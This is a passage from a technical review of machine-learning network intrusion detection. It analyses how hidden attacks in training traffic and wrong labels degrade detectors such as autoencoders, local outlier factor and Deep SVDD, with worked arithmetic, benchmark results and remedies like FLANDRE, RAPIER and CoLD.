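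*Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Masakuna et al., 2024) lists three ways attacks can get into normal training traffic: an attack may already be under way when recording starts, equipment may be misconfigured, or an attacker may plant traffic on purpose. Most experiments imitate accidental contamination by mixing unaltered attack records into benign ones.

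### How hidden attacks lower recall

Contamination lowers recall partly because the model learns to treat the attack as normal. For example, an autoencoder early in training might have a reconstruction error of about 1 on benign flows and about 100 on attack flows. If 2% of the training flows are attacks, they contribute 2.00 of the 2.98 average error, or about two-thirds. Training reduces the average error, so it will tend to improve the reconstruction of the attack flows. Flows from one attack tool are nearly identical, so the network can reconstruct them well using little of its capacity, and the attack then gets a low anomaly score.

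Contamination can also raise the alarm threshold. Engineers without labelled attacks often set the threshold at a percentile of the training scores. At the 99th percentile, they expect about 1% of benign traffic to trigger an alarm. Suppose 2% of the training records are attacks and the model still scores all of them above every benign record. Only half of those attacks then score above the threshold, so the detector will miss about half of any similar attacks later, even though it ranks attacks and benign traffic perfectly.

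More generally, let a be the share of training records above the threshold and c the share that are attacks. If c is larger than a, recall on similar attacks can't exceed about a/c, so F1 can't exceed about 2a/(a + c) even with no false alarms. The table shows these limits for a threshold at the 99th percentile.

| Attacks in the training data | Highest possible recall | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|
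| 1% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.18 |

Hidden attacks reduce recall more when the threshold is stricter. If a team sets its threshold on contaminated traffic to allow 3.4 false alarms per million flows, about 7 attack flows per million in that traffic are enough to halve recall.

Some detectors instead set the threshold at the mean training score plus one standard deviation, which hidden attacks can raise. If benign records score close to 0 and a hidden 2% score 100, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 14 and the threshold is 16. The detector would still catch a repeat of the hidden attack, but it would miss a subtler attack that scores 10. With clean training data, the threshold would be close to 0 and the detector would catch both.

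The area under the ROC curve helps separate the two effects because it doesn't depend on a threshold. If recall falls while the area stays the same, the threshold is the likely cause. If the area falls too, the model has become worse at ranking attacks above benign traffic.

### Adding attacks to the training data on purpose

Nkashama and colleagues tested six deep-learning detectors with a procedure that changes only the training data:

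1. Put a fixed share of the benign records, drawn at random, in the training set and the rest in the test set.
2. Set aside 20% or 40% of the attack records as a pool for contamination, and put the rest in the test set.
3. Add attacks from the pool to the training set until they reach the chosen share, then train the detector without labels.
4. Use the labels of 20% of the test set to find the threshold with the best F1.
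5. Calculate F1 on the other 80%.

They repeated this 20 times at each contamination rate. The share of attacks in the test set stays the same throughout, so it can't explain a change in F1. The table gives average F1 scores in percent for three of the detectors. DAGMM estimates how densely the training records fill each region of the data and flags flows in sparse regions. DSEBM learns to assign each flow an "energy", which is low for traffic like the training data.

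| Detector | KDD Cup 99, clean | 5% attacks | 12% attacks | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, clean | 5% attacks | 12% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 93.8 | 82.7 | 69.9 | 60.2 | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| DAGMM | 93.8 | 76.3 | 40.7 | 41.7 | 30.4 | 15.9 |
| DSEBM | 96.7 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 32.9 | 32.5 | 31.8 |

The autoencoder lost a quarter of its F1 on KDD Cup 99 and more than 60% of it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Nkashama and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how distinct the attacks are from benign traffic. In a two-dimensional projection, attacks in KDD Cup 99 mostly lie apart from benign traffic, while infiltration attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 overlap with it. On a corrected version of the 2018 data, the detectors scored higher with clean training data, but their scores fell steeply as contamination increased.

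DSEBM looks robust on both datasets, but its F1 on the 2018 data is low to begin with, so it has little room to fall. Attacks make up 17% of that dataset, so flagging every flow would give an F1 of 29%. The autoencoder's F1 of 23.4% is lower than this, which is odd because the threshold was chosen to maximise F1, and suggests that the search didn't include very low thresholds.

DSEBM was robust on KDD Cup 99 but not on NSL-KDD, which contains the same 1998 traffic without the duplicates. On NSL-KDD, its F1 fell from 93.4% to 78.5% at 12% contamination. The autoencoder did better on NSL-KDD than on KDD Cup 99, with its F1 falling only from 94.2% to 81.3%. A detector that withstands contamination on one dataset may therefore not withstand it on a closely related one.

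The hidden attacks and the test attacks come from the same random shuffle, so many test attacks have near-copies in the training data. These near-copies would help a supervised classifier, because they would be correctly labeled, but they harm this detector because it learns them as normal. The experiment therefore represents an infection that was present during training and continues afterwards. It probably overstates how much hidden attacks impair detection of a new attack that looks nothing like them.

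Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, also found that the damage depends on the dataset. They used Deep SVDD, a neural network that maps each flow to a point and learns to gather the training points inside a small sphere. A new flow's anomaly score is based on its distance from the centre. When attacks made up 10% of the training data, F1 fell from 0.876 to 0.590 on one day of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but only from 0.973 to 0.925 on ToN_IoT.

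Part of this contrast arises because the F1 score from flagging every flow as an attack depends on the share of attacks in the test set. The ToN_IoT data has about 161,000 attack flows and 50,000 benign ones. If the test set has the same mix, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.87. On that assumption, contamination removed about 45% of the detector's lead over this trivial score. On the 2018 data, where 28% of flows are attacks, the trivial score is 0.44 and contamination removed about 65% of the lead. The 2018 result is still worse, but the gap between the two datasets is narrower than in the raw scores.

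### Why detectors that compare neighbours fail first

The broadest comparison of detector types uses sensor data from a water-treatment testbed, not network traffic. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) trained 11 normal-only detectors on readings from normal operation, then added attack readings to the training data, equal to 1% to 10% of the normal readings. The table shows F1 for six of the detectors when the added readings were a random sample. The last column shows each detector's largest fall in F1 across all the rates and kinds of contamination in the study.

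| Detector | Clean | 1% attacks added | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.398 | 0.660 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.335 | 0.648 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.874 | 0.305 | 0.674 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | little change | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | little change | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | little change | 0.000 |

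The three detectors that fail first all judge a record by the training records closest to it. The k-nearest-neighbours detector in this study uses the distance to the fifth-closest training record as its score. An attack record is normally far from all the training records. One hidden copy of the attack makes no difference, because the fifth-closest record is still a distant benign one. Five hidden copies bring the distance close to zero. The number of benign records doesn't matter, so a tiny percentage of contamination is enough to hide the attack in a large training set. In this experiment the detector trained on a sample of 50,000 records, of which about 500 would be attacks at the 1% level.

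Local outlier factor compares the density of the training data around a record with the density around its neighbours, here the nearest 20. If an attack has at least 20 hidden copies, its neighbours are copies too, so the two densities are about the same, as they are for normal data. Angle-based detection flags a record when its neighbours all lie in much the same direction, as they do for a record far outside the benign data. Hidden copies surround the record, so its neighbours no longer lie in one direction.

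An isolation forest makes random cuts through the data and counts how many it takes to separate a record from the rest. Unusual records need few cuts. Each tree uses only 256 training records, so at 1% contamination it contains two or three attack readings, which are still easy to separate. This keeps the forest stable, but even with clean training data it missed 42% of the attacks, compared with 14% for local outlier factor. An operator who is confident that the data is clean would choose local outlier factor. One who isn't might prefer principal component analysis, which scored higher than the forest at every contamination level in the study.

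Neural networks were in between. The autoencoder's score declined gradually to 0.566 at 10% contamination. A version that reads sequences of 30 readings had the best score with clean training data, 0.881, but dropped to 0.440 at 1% contamination. That drop is harder to interpret because the experiment appended randomly drawn attack readings to the training sequence, so the contaminated sequences combine readings from unrelated times.

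Ozbek and colleagues' data split probably increases the damage to neighbour-based methods. For every method except the sequence model, they split the data randomly, which can put readings from adjacent moments in different sets. Many test attacks would then have an almost identical reading among the attacks hidden in the training data. When they hid attacks close to the average normal reading instead of a random sample, the neighbour-based methods still worked at low contamination rates but failed at higher ones. Adding noise to normal readings did little harm at the single noise level they tried.

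Some evidence suggests that the pattern carries over to network traffic. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) removed suspected attacks from contaminated training data and retrained several detectors. On two network datasets, one of them a revised KDD Cup 99, the F1 of local outlier factor rose by between 0.47 and 0.58. However, isolation forest gained 0.46 on one of the two (two tables in the paper disagree about which), so it isn't always immune to contamination. Their tests include much heavier contamination than 10%, which may explain the difference.

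### The labels behind these results

All of these experiments train without labels but use labelled attacks to choose a threshold or a stopping point. Nkashama and colleagues choose the threshold on a labelled part of the test set. Ozbek and colleagues choose a new threshold for each contaminated model, using clean validation data with labelled attacks. Masakuna and colleagues use 20% of the test data to set thresholds and decide when to stop training.

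The experiments therefore measure how hidden attacks damage the model, but not how they raise the threshold. At 12% contamination, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores could catch at most a twelfth of attacks like the hidden ones, which limits F1 to about 15%. The autoencoder's 69.9% on KDD Cup 99 is much higher than an operator could expect from that rule.

Kamiguchi and Nishio measure F1 on the test set throughout 100 rounds of training and report each run's highest value. They say this stopping point isn't available in practice and use it only to compare methods on equal terms. The choice of stopping point affects some methods more than others. On contaminated data, the F1 of ordinary Deep SVDD often peaked sharply and then fell, which would happen if the network learned the common benign traffic first and the rarer attacks later. Without labels, an operator wouldn't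 know when to stop, so the F1 of 0.590 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is also optimistic.

An operator with enough labelled examples of the hidden attack to choose a threshold could also use them to search the training data for the attack and delete it. The experiments are most relevant when no such examples exist, but an operator could not then choose the thresholds used in the experiments.

### The botnet hidden in UGR'16

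The UGR'16 dataset contains a real case of contamination. Its traffic from March to June 2016 was meant to represent normal activity, and the staged attacks for testing follow in July and August. *GEE* (2019), which used the dataset to test an autoencoder, cautioned that the background traffic probably contained some undetected attacks. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Fuentes García found one of them, an unlabelled anomaly in June that made the botnet in the test months harder to detect.

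Camacho, Wasielewska and colleagues (2023), in *Quality In / Quality Out*, measured the effect of hidden attacks in training traffic. They summarised each minute of traffic as 134 counts, such as the number of flows to a given port, and trained two very different detectors, a linear model based on principal component analysis and a one-class support vector machine with a curved boundary. The choice of detector made hardly any difference, but leaving June out of the training data greatly improved the area under the ROC curve for both. Almost all of the gain came from botnet traffic.

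They traced this to Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a protocol that botnets have used to receive commands. Compared with March to May, minutes with botnet traffic stand out for their high number of flows to and from the IRC port. Once June is included, high IRC counts become part of normal traffic. To check this, Camacho and colleagues trained on March to May again but deleted the two IRC counts. Botnet detection became poor again, which is good evidence that IRC traffic explains the effect.

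The staged botnet traffic in UGR'16 comes from another network, which limits how far the result generalises. *Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter* (2023) explains that the times and addresses in this traffic were changed to fit the dataset. The hidden botnet and the staged one also both use IRC, so one masks the other. A botnet that received its commands through web traffic might not have been masked.

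In *Methodology for the Detection of Contaminated Training Datasets*, Medina-Arco, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2024) found signs that the contamination began before June. They used KitNET, a detector made of many small autoencoders, and removed all labelled attacks from the training months. The table shows how well KitNET detected the attacks in July and August.

| Training months | F1 | Area under ROC curve | Botnet detected | DoS detected | Scans by four machines detected |
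|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.27 | about 0.95 | 4% | 34% | 51% |
| March and April | 0.76 | about 0.95 | 74% | 64% | 72% |
| March to May | 0.36 | 0.89 | 1% | 56% | 57% |

Adding May to the training data cut F1 by more than half and almost eliminated botnet detection. The smaller falls for DoS and scans are consistent with a higher threshold, which makes every kind of attack harder to detect. KitNET's threshold is based on its scores for part of the training data, so both effects of contamination can occur here. The area under the ROC curve also fell, which shows that KitNET became worse at ranking attacks above normal traffic.

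Contamination doesn't necessarily explain every low score. In the first row, with March alone, F1 was even lower than with May included, although nobody has reported hidden botnet traffic in March. The area under the curve was about the same as for March and April together, so the model ranked traffic well but the threshold was badly placed. With only one month of data, the scores used to set the threshold may not have been representative.

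The two teams also disagree about May. Camacho and colleagues trained on March to May and detected the botnet well, while Medina-Arco and colleagues detected almost none of it. Their IRC counts rise clearly only from the last days of the month. One possible explanation is that KitNET, in their set-up, adjusts its autoencoders on 70% of the training data and sets the threshold on the other 30%. If the data is split in time order, the threshold for March to May would come mostly from May's traffic, which would magnify the effect of a few contaminated days. Camacho and colleagues also judged their detectors across all thresholds, so a badly placed threshold couldn't lower their scores.

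To find out when the contamination began, Medina-Arco and colleagues trained KitNET on 40-day periods, each starting a day later than the last. F1 was highest for the first period, halved to 0.32 when the period reached 19 May, and fell to a low of 0.08 when it reached 29 May. *Methodology for the Detection of Contaminated Training Datasets* concludes that traces of the botnet were present by 19 May. That date is less certain than the contamination in June, because F1 can also fall when benign traffic changes, and F1 had already dropped in an earlier test when the training period reached 3 May.

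The staged test data also has attacks hidden in its normal traffic. Camacho and colleagues examined supposedly benign minutes from July and August that had high anomaly scores and found that they followed an attack pattern. A detector that correctly flags those minutes is therefore charged with false alarms.

Researchers still use the dataset's first months as normal traffic. *Unsupervised Network Anomaly Detection with Autoencoders and Traffic Images* (2025) trains on 320,000 images from those months, each showing one second of traffic, and tests only on DoS attacks and scans. Botnet traffic hidden in the training data may have little effect on that test, but the result doesn't show how well the method detects botnets.

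### How much contamination is realistic?

Experiments often add 5% to 12% attack traffic to the normal training data, and some add as much as 40%. The UGR'16 dataset gives an idea of how much unwanted traffic an internet provider carries. According to the counts in *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020), spam makes up 1.96% of its flows, SSH scans 0.46% and UDP scans 0.03%. Researchers found these in the provider's own traffic, so a model trained on that traffic without any labelling would have learned from data that was at least 2.4% contaminated. The remaining labelled traffic, including botnet flows at 0.04%, comes from staged and imported attacks.

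Infection rates give another estimate of contamination, but they measure the share of devices infected, not the share of flows that are attacks. Kamiguchi and Nishio cite a 2023 report by the network equipment maker Nokia, which found that about 0.1% of connected devices and about 2% of residential networks were infected each month. The share of attack flows depends on what the infected device does. In a network of 1,000 devices that each produce 1,000 benign flows a day, one infected device that contacts its controller every ten minutes adds 144 flows a day, and contamination is 0.014%. If it scans other machines and adds 100,000 flows a day, contamination is 9%.

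Scans and floods could therefore plausibly make up a large share of the training traffic, though operators are also most likely to notice and delete them. For quiet attacks, rates well below 1% are more realistic, and few experiments test rates that low. The water-plant study's results at 1% suggest that even these lower rates can ruin a neighbour-based detector if the hidden records closely resemble later attacks.

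The contamination rate also depends on the unit of analysis. If a botnet sends one flow a minute on a link that carries 20,000 flows a minute, it contaminates 0.005% of flows. But if the detector summarises traffic by the minute, as in both UGR'16 studies, every minute contains some botnet traffic. This matters more when one flow noticeably changes a count, as it might on a port that is otherwise almost unused, such as IRC's.

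### Limiting the damage

One remedy changes what the model can learn. Nkashama and colleagues added a penalty to the autoencoder's training error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − m‖²

Here z is the set of numbers in the network's narrow middle layer for a record, m is a centre learned during training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping all records near one centre leaves less room to represent attacks as a separate group. At 12% contamination, the penalty raised F1 on KDD Cup 99 from 69.9% to 93.3%, almost the same as with clean data. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018 it raised F1 from 23.4% to 42.0%, which is 21 points below the same model's score with clean data. The penalty helps less where attacks resemble benign traffic.

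The remedy of Kamiguchi and Nishio, called FLANDRE, relies on attacks being concentrated in a few places. It uses federated learning, in which several sites train copies of one model on their own data and share only the results of training. Their simulation has 100 gateways, each collecting traffic from a group of devices. Twenty of the gateways have infected devices, and half of the flows at each of those are attacks. Training proceeds in rounds:

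1. A central server sends the current model to every gateway.
2. Each gateway trains the model on its own traffic and sends back the changes.
3. After a warm-up period, the server measures how far each gateway's model has moved from the shared one, and uses these distances to divide the gateways into two groups.
4. The server drops the group with the larger average distance and averages the changes from the rest to make the next shared model.

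On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this raised F1 from 0.590 to 0.823, compared with 0.876 for clean training. Federated learning without excluding gateways reached only 0.630, so most of the gain comes from the exclusion. On ToN_IoT, FLANDRE scored 0.969, within 0.004 of the clean result. LOE-S, a general method for contaminated data, did no better than ordinary Deep SVDD on any of the study's three datasets, so a method that works in other fields may not help with network traffic.

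The simulation favours FLANDRE by assigning benign flows to gateways at random, so all the clean gateways have similar traffic. On a real network, a hospital's gateway may differ from an office's as much as an infected one does, and the server might drop the hospital's gateway. The detector would then raise false alarms on that hospital's ordinary traffic. FLANDRE also divides the gateways into two groups and drops one group whether or not any gateways are infected. Kamiguchi and Nishio leave differences in normal traffic between sites to future work.

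A third approach is to clean the data before training the detector. Masakuna and colleagues briefly train an autoencoder on the contaminated data and measure how closely its output matches each record after each of the first ten passes. They expect the match to fluctuate more for attacks than for benign records. They then use an isolation forest to find records with unusual fluctuations and delete them. Engineers can train any detector on the remaining records without knowing the contamination rate.

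F1 improved by an average of 11.2% across eight detectors and ten datasets, some of which contain images or medical data. The gain was large for local outlier factor, but an ordinary autoencoder gained nothing on Kitsune, a dataset of traffic from surveillance cameras. The method works poorly when attacks exceed about 23% of the data, because attacks that common are no longer unusual. It also deletes records from clean data. It keeps at least 90% of benign records, but those it deletes are likely to be the rarest, and a detector trained without them may flag similar records later.

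Operators who have some labelled traffic can filter the rest more strictly. *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (2026) describes a detector that trains on labelled data and adds unlabelled traffic only if the model classifies it as benign. With 15% contamination, the detector admitted fewer than 22% of the unlabelled time windows. Most of its filtering mistakes involved slow, low-rate attacks whose features resembled those of benign traffic.

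## What happens when a classifier is trained on wrong labels?

A supervised classifier needs most of its training labels to be right. Operators of working networks have no timetable of attacks to label from, so they use rules, lists and their own judgement, each of which produces its own kind of error. The harm depends more on whether the errors follow a pattern than on how many labels are wrong.

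### How operators label traffic

An operator can run a rule-based detector such as Snort over recorded traffic and label whatever triggers a rule as an attack. A new attack variant gets a benign label until someone writes a rule for it. In their survey of labelling methods, *Datasets are not Enough*, Guerra, Catania and Veas (2021) warn that flows without an alert need closer inspection before being treated as normal. Some projects keep only the flows that the rules classify with high confidence. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but discards the difficult cases, which would improve a detector most.

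A blocklist labels a flow by the address or domain name at the other end, so it misses malware whose servers aren't on the list yet. Lists of trusted sites cause the opposite error. *Low-Quality Training Data Only?* (Qing, Yin and colleagues, 2023) notes that administrators often recognise normal traffic by its domain name and may label a visit to an unfamiliar site as malicious. Verdicts on malware can also change from year to year.

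Labelling traffic by attack time window, as in CIC-IDS2017, also labels harmless traffic as attacks. Guerra and colleagues describe an attacker who connects to a file server and then sends an exploit. The packets that open the connection look the same as a legitimate client's but get the same label as the exploit. Traffic from before the first attack is labelled benign on the assumption that the network was clean.

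Analysts label traffic more accurately than automated methods, but they are slow, and encryption hides the content they would need to check. To save their time, some systems let a model label the easy flows and send only the uncertain ones to a person. One system that Guerra and colleagues describe accepts a random forest's label if more than 95% of the trees vote for it. If the forest has learned to label some attack as benign with that much agreement, no analyst will see those flows.

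### Random, class-dependent and feature-dependent errors

Suppose a training set has 1,000 benign flows, 1,000 flood flows and 1,000 botnet flows, and 300 of the 3,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, every flow is equally likely to be mislabeled, as when an analyst accidentally clicks the wrong button.

| True kind | Labelled benign | Labelled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 900 | 100 |
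| Flood | 100 | 900 |
| Botnet | 100 | 900 |

With class-dependent noise, the chance that a flow is mislabeled depends only on its true class. Here the errors affect only botnet flows.

| True kind | Labelled benign | Labelled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,000 | 0 |
| Flood | 0 | 1,000 |
| Botnet | 300 | 700 |

With feature-dependent noise, the chance that a flow is mislabeled depends on the flow's features. A blocklist that covers only some of the botnet's servers would produce this table.

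| True kind | Labelled benign | Labelled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,000 | 0 |
| Flood | 0 | 1,000 |
| Botnet, listed server | 0 | 700 |
| Botnet, unlisted server | 300 | 0 |

The last two tables have the same totals for each class, but they can lead to different detectors. In the class-dependent case, any group of similar botnet flows has about 70% attack labels, so a classifier will usually flag the whole group. In the feature-dependent case, flows to unlisted servers are all mislabeled. If they also differ from the other botnet flows in packet size, for example, the classifier can learn to treat them as benign. If they differ only in their address, and the engineers have removed addresses from the features, the classifier can't separate the two groups and will probably flag both.

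### How wrong labels move the boundary

Take all flows with a particular combination of features, and let p be the probability that such a flow is an attack. Let a be the share of attack flows labelled benign and b the share of benign flows labelled as attacks. If a and b don't depend on the features, the probability that one of these flows has an attack label is:

q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

A classifier with enough data learns q instead of p. If it raises an alarm when q is above ½, and a + b is less than 1, it flags a flow only when:

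p > (½ − b) / (1 − a − b)

If 20% of attacks and 20% of benign flows are mislabelled, the right-hand side is still ½ and the boundary doesn't move. If 40% of attacks are labelled benign and no benign flows are mislabelled, the right-hand side rises to 0.83, so the classifier misses attacks that look somewhat like benign traffic. Once half of the attacks are labelled benign, the right-hand side reaches 1 and the classifier flags nothing.

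Lowering the alarm threshold can undo this shift, because q still rises with p. If 60% of attacks are labelled benign, a threshold of 0.2 gives the same boundary as correct labels would, but choosing that threshold requires knowing the error rate.

No threshold helps if an entire attack type is labelled benign. Suppose the training data has 9,000 flood flows and 1,000 botnet flows, and 1,000 of these attack flows have the wrong label. Suppose also that flood, botnet and benign traffic all look different from one another.

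| Where the 1,000 errors are | Botnet flows with attack labels | Flood recall | Botnet recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 900 of 1,000 | about 100% | about 100% |
| All on the botnet | 0 of 1,000 | about 100% | about 0% |

In the first row, correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one for both attack types. In the second, all 1,000 botnet examples are labelled benign, so the classifier learns that botnet traffic is benign. If it missed only the botnet traffic and raised no false alarms, its F1 on a correctly labelled test set with the same mix would still be 0.947, because botnet traffic is only a tenth of the attack flows.

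A flexible model can also memorise individual errors. A decision tree with no depth limit keeps splitting until each leaf holds a single label, if the features allow it. A wrongly labelled flow can then get its own leaf, and any later flow that lands there gets the wrong label. Averaging over many similar flows reduces this problem. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a model that copies the label of the most similar training flow is wrong about 20% of the time. A model that takes a majority vote among the 15 most similar flows is wrong about 0.4% of the time, if all 15 have the same true class as the new flow. If 40% of labels are wrong, the majority vote is wrong about 21% of the time.

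Attacks in benchmark datasets have many near-copies, so correctly labeled examples easily outnumber scattered mislabeled ones. A classifier that withstands random label noise on a benchmark may therefore owe much of its robustness to the repetitive data.

### Adding wrong labels to a benchmark

In *CoLD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added errors to the training labels of two datasets and left the test labels unchanged. One was a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, reduced to nine classes of at least 1,000 flows each. The other, MALTLS-22, has benign traffic and 22 kinds of encrypted malware traffic. The table shows macro F1 in percent when they relabelled a given share of attack flows as benign.

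| Method | CIC-IDS2017, no noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | MALTLS-22, no noise | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACID | 99.3 | 98.1 | 89.0 | 5.7 | 92.4 | 79.6 | 69.5 | 2.5 |
| Co-Teaching+ | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 6.3 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 3.0 |
| MCRe | 98.9 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 83.3 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| CoLD | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 95.4 | 93.0 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 86.5 |

ACID is an intrusion detector with no special protection against wrong labels. Co-Teaching+ trains two neural networks that choose training examples for each other, so that neither simply reinforces its own mistakes. MCRe and CoLD try to find and remove wrong labels before training the final classifier.

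The formula predicts the collapse between 40% and 60% noise. At 60%, most flows of every attack type have a benign label, so a classifier that follows the majority labels everything benign. Benign traffic makes up 32.5% of the CIC-IDS2017 subset, so labelling every flow benign gives that class an F1 of 49% and the other eight classes zero, for a macro F1 of 5.5%. The same calculation gives 2.3% on MALTLS-22. ACID and Co-Teaching+ scored close to these values, so they had learned almost nothing beyond the most common label. A lower alarm threshold might have recovered some of the loss.

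CoLD gets around the majority label by learning from the features first:

1. Reorder the features so that related ones are next to each other, and divide them into overlapping subsets.
2. Train a neural network, without labels, to reconstruct the whole flow from each subset and to produce similar internal representations for subsets of the same flow.
3. Use a mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping clusters, to assign a class to each subset.
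4. Keep the flow only if every subset's class matches its recorded label.
5. Train the final classifier on the flows that remain.

Much of the benefit comes from the removal step. With 40% label noise in both directions, leaving that step out lowered macro F1 from 98.5% to 89.3% on CIC-IDS2017 and from 91.8% to 85.9% on MALTLS-22.

Removing flows can also discard correct labels. MCRe scored 88.5% on MALTLS-22 with no added noise, below both ACID and Co-Teaching+. Yang and colleagues attribute this to MCRe deleting correctly labelled flows far from the centre of their class. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *NCRT*, call this the problem of telling wrong labels from hard examples. A correctly labelled rare attack may have mostly benign neighbours, just like a benign flow mislabelled as an attack. Their method compares each flow's label with those of similar flows in several ways before changing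 it.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues also tested CoLD on OpTC, a dataset of activity logs from an enterprise network. They used a detector built on features from a system called Flash. With 40% of attacks relabelled as benign, CoLD raised the detector's F1 from 85.2% to 93.8%. With 10% relabelled, the gain was only 0.2 points.

### Correcting labels by density

Qing and colleagues built an earlier system, RAPIER, for encrypted traffic. It assumes that benign flows resemble one another and form a dense region, while malicious flows come from many kinds of malware and are more scattered. With 500 flows labelled benign and 500 labelled malicious, the correction works as follows:

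1. Train an autoencoder, without labels, to compress the lengths of each flow's first 50 packets into 32 numbers.
2. Train a density model on the 500 flows labelled benign. It estimates how common each combination of numbers is, as p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x₃₂ | x₁ … x₃₁).
3. Calculate the density of all 1,000 flows and select the 500 with the highest.
4. From those, take the 250 with the smallest average distance to the others and label them benign.
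5. From the remaining 750 flows, take the 250 farthest from this benign core and label them malicious.
6. Train seven ordinary classifiers on these 500 flows and use them together to label the other 500.

The recorded labels matter only in the second step. As long as most flows labelled benign really are benign, the density model should favour benign traffic. RAPIER then generates artificial flows to enlarge the training set, so its final score doesn't measure label correction alone.

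Qing and colleagues trained on the first day of each public dataset and tested on later days, with ten benign flows for every malicious one. With 45% of the labels in each class flipped, RAPIER had an F1 of 0.770 on tunnels hidden in encrypted domain-name lookups and 0.776 on a mix of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and malware traffic. Its F1 was 0.855 when they added the tunnels to the mixed test set as a new kind of attack.

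The training sets in the next table are twice as large. ETA is a random forest that uses packet lengths and details of the encrypted connection's setup, and FS-Net is a neural network that reads sequences of packet lengths. The company data comes from a security firm, which labelled it with threat intelligence and expert checks.

| Method | IDS2018 and malware, 20% flipped | 45% flipped | Company data, 20% flipped | 45% flipped |
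|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Net | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| FS-Net with Co-Teaching | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| ETA | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| RAPIER | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

RAPIER is far better at 45% noise, but at 20% the plain random forest beats it on the first dataset. ETA's scores vary widely between training sets, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.31 in this table, so its averages are uncertain.

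RAPIER's correction leaves a fairly constant share of wrong labels, whatever the initial rate. On average, 8.5% of labels were still wrong on the tunnel data and 15.8% on the malware data, while the share on the company data was below 4.3%. We would expect this from a method that mostly ignores the recorded labels, but it means that correction could make mostly correct labels worse. If only 5% of labels in the malware dataset were wrong to begin with, RAPIER would probably increase the number of errors.

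### Wrong labels and new attacks together

When a new attack appears, operators have few examples of it and are least sure of their labels. In *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels*, Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on common classes and then added three rare attack types with up to ten labelled flows each. Their method, NAFN, calculates the average position of each new class, recalculates it from the closest flows, and removes flows that fit another class better. It then replaces them with artificial examples. When 10% to 50% of the new labels were wrong, NAFN raised F1 on the new classes by up to 52% compared with leaving the errors in.

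The wrong labels in the NAFN experiment only swap one new attack for another. With three new classes and 50% noise, half of the flows in each class keep the correct label and a quarter get each of the other two, so the correct label is still the most common. The experiment doesn't cover a new attack that the operator's tools label as benign. Engineers also have to set the share of flows that NAFN removes, although they wouldn't normally know the error rate.

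Two other methods correct labels and also look for attacks that are absent from the training data. *When Unknown Threat Meets Label Noise* (2025) describes AEGIS-Net, which corrects labels and then flags flows that are far from all known classes. With 50% class-dependent noise, the paper reports 89.0% accuracy on known attacks and 98.8% in detecting unknown ones. *Fine-Grained Detection and Analysis of Unknown Encrypted Malicious Traffic* (Meng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes training flows whose true class isn't among the available labels, such as a new malware family filed under an old name. It reports accuracy and F1 above 94% at 50% noise. Both results come from MAL_TLS2023, a dataset of encrypted malware traffic.

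### Artificial errors and real ones

Most of these experiments use far more label noise than is known to exist in the benchmarks. Audits of CIC-IDS2017 found that about 3% of its labels are questionable. In the CoLD study, relabelling 10% of attacks lowered ACID's macro F1 on that dataset by only 0.1 points, so label correction had almost no loss to recover. Label error rates on a working network could be much higher, but few operators have measured them.

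The pattern of errors also matters, and Qing and colleagues ran one of the few tests of this. They labelled benign flows as malicious if their domain was outside a list of the million most popular sites, and labelled one type of malware at a time as normal. ETA's F1 was 30% lower on average than with random flips, while RAPIER's differed by less than 0.03. This supports the argument that consistent errors do more harm than random ones, and it is better evidence for RAPIER than the test with random flips.

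RAPIER's density assumption may not hold for DDoS attacks. A flood produces thousands of nearly identical flows, which are denser than most benign traffic. If enough of them had benign labels, the density model would probably place them in the benign core, and the correction would then spread the error. RAPIER also depends on its packet-length features. When Qing and colleagues replaced them with CICFlowMeter features, which many benchmark detectors use, F1 fell to zero.

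Their main malware dataset may also favour the method. It combines benign traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which had little malicious traffic, with malicious traffic from a separate malware collection. Guerra and colleagues warn that merging recordings from different environments can make attacks easy to pick out, so some of the difference in density could come from differences between the recordings.

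These studies also keep the test labels clean, or at least as clean as those in the original dataset, so any improvement shows up in the score. If an operator's test labels come from the same faulty rules as the training labels, correcting only the training labels can lower the measured F1.

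## How do detectors handle kinds of traffic that were absent from training?

Correct labels help only with kinds of traffic that someone has recorded. A working network also carries unseen classes, which are kinds of attack or benign traffic absent from the training data. An ordinary classifier has to assign each flow from an unseen class to one of the classes it was trained on.

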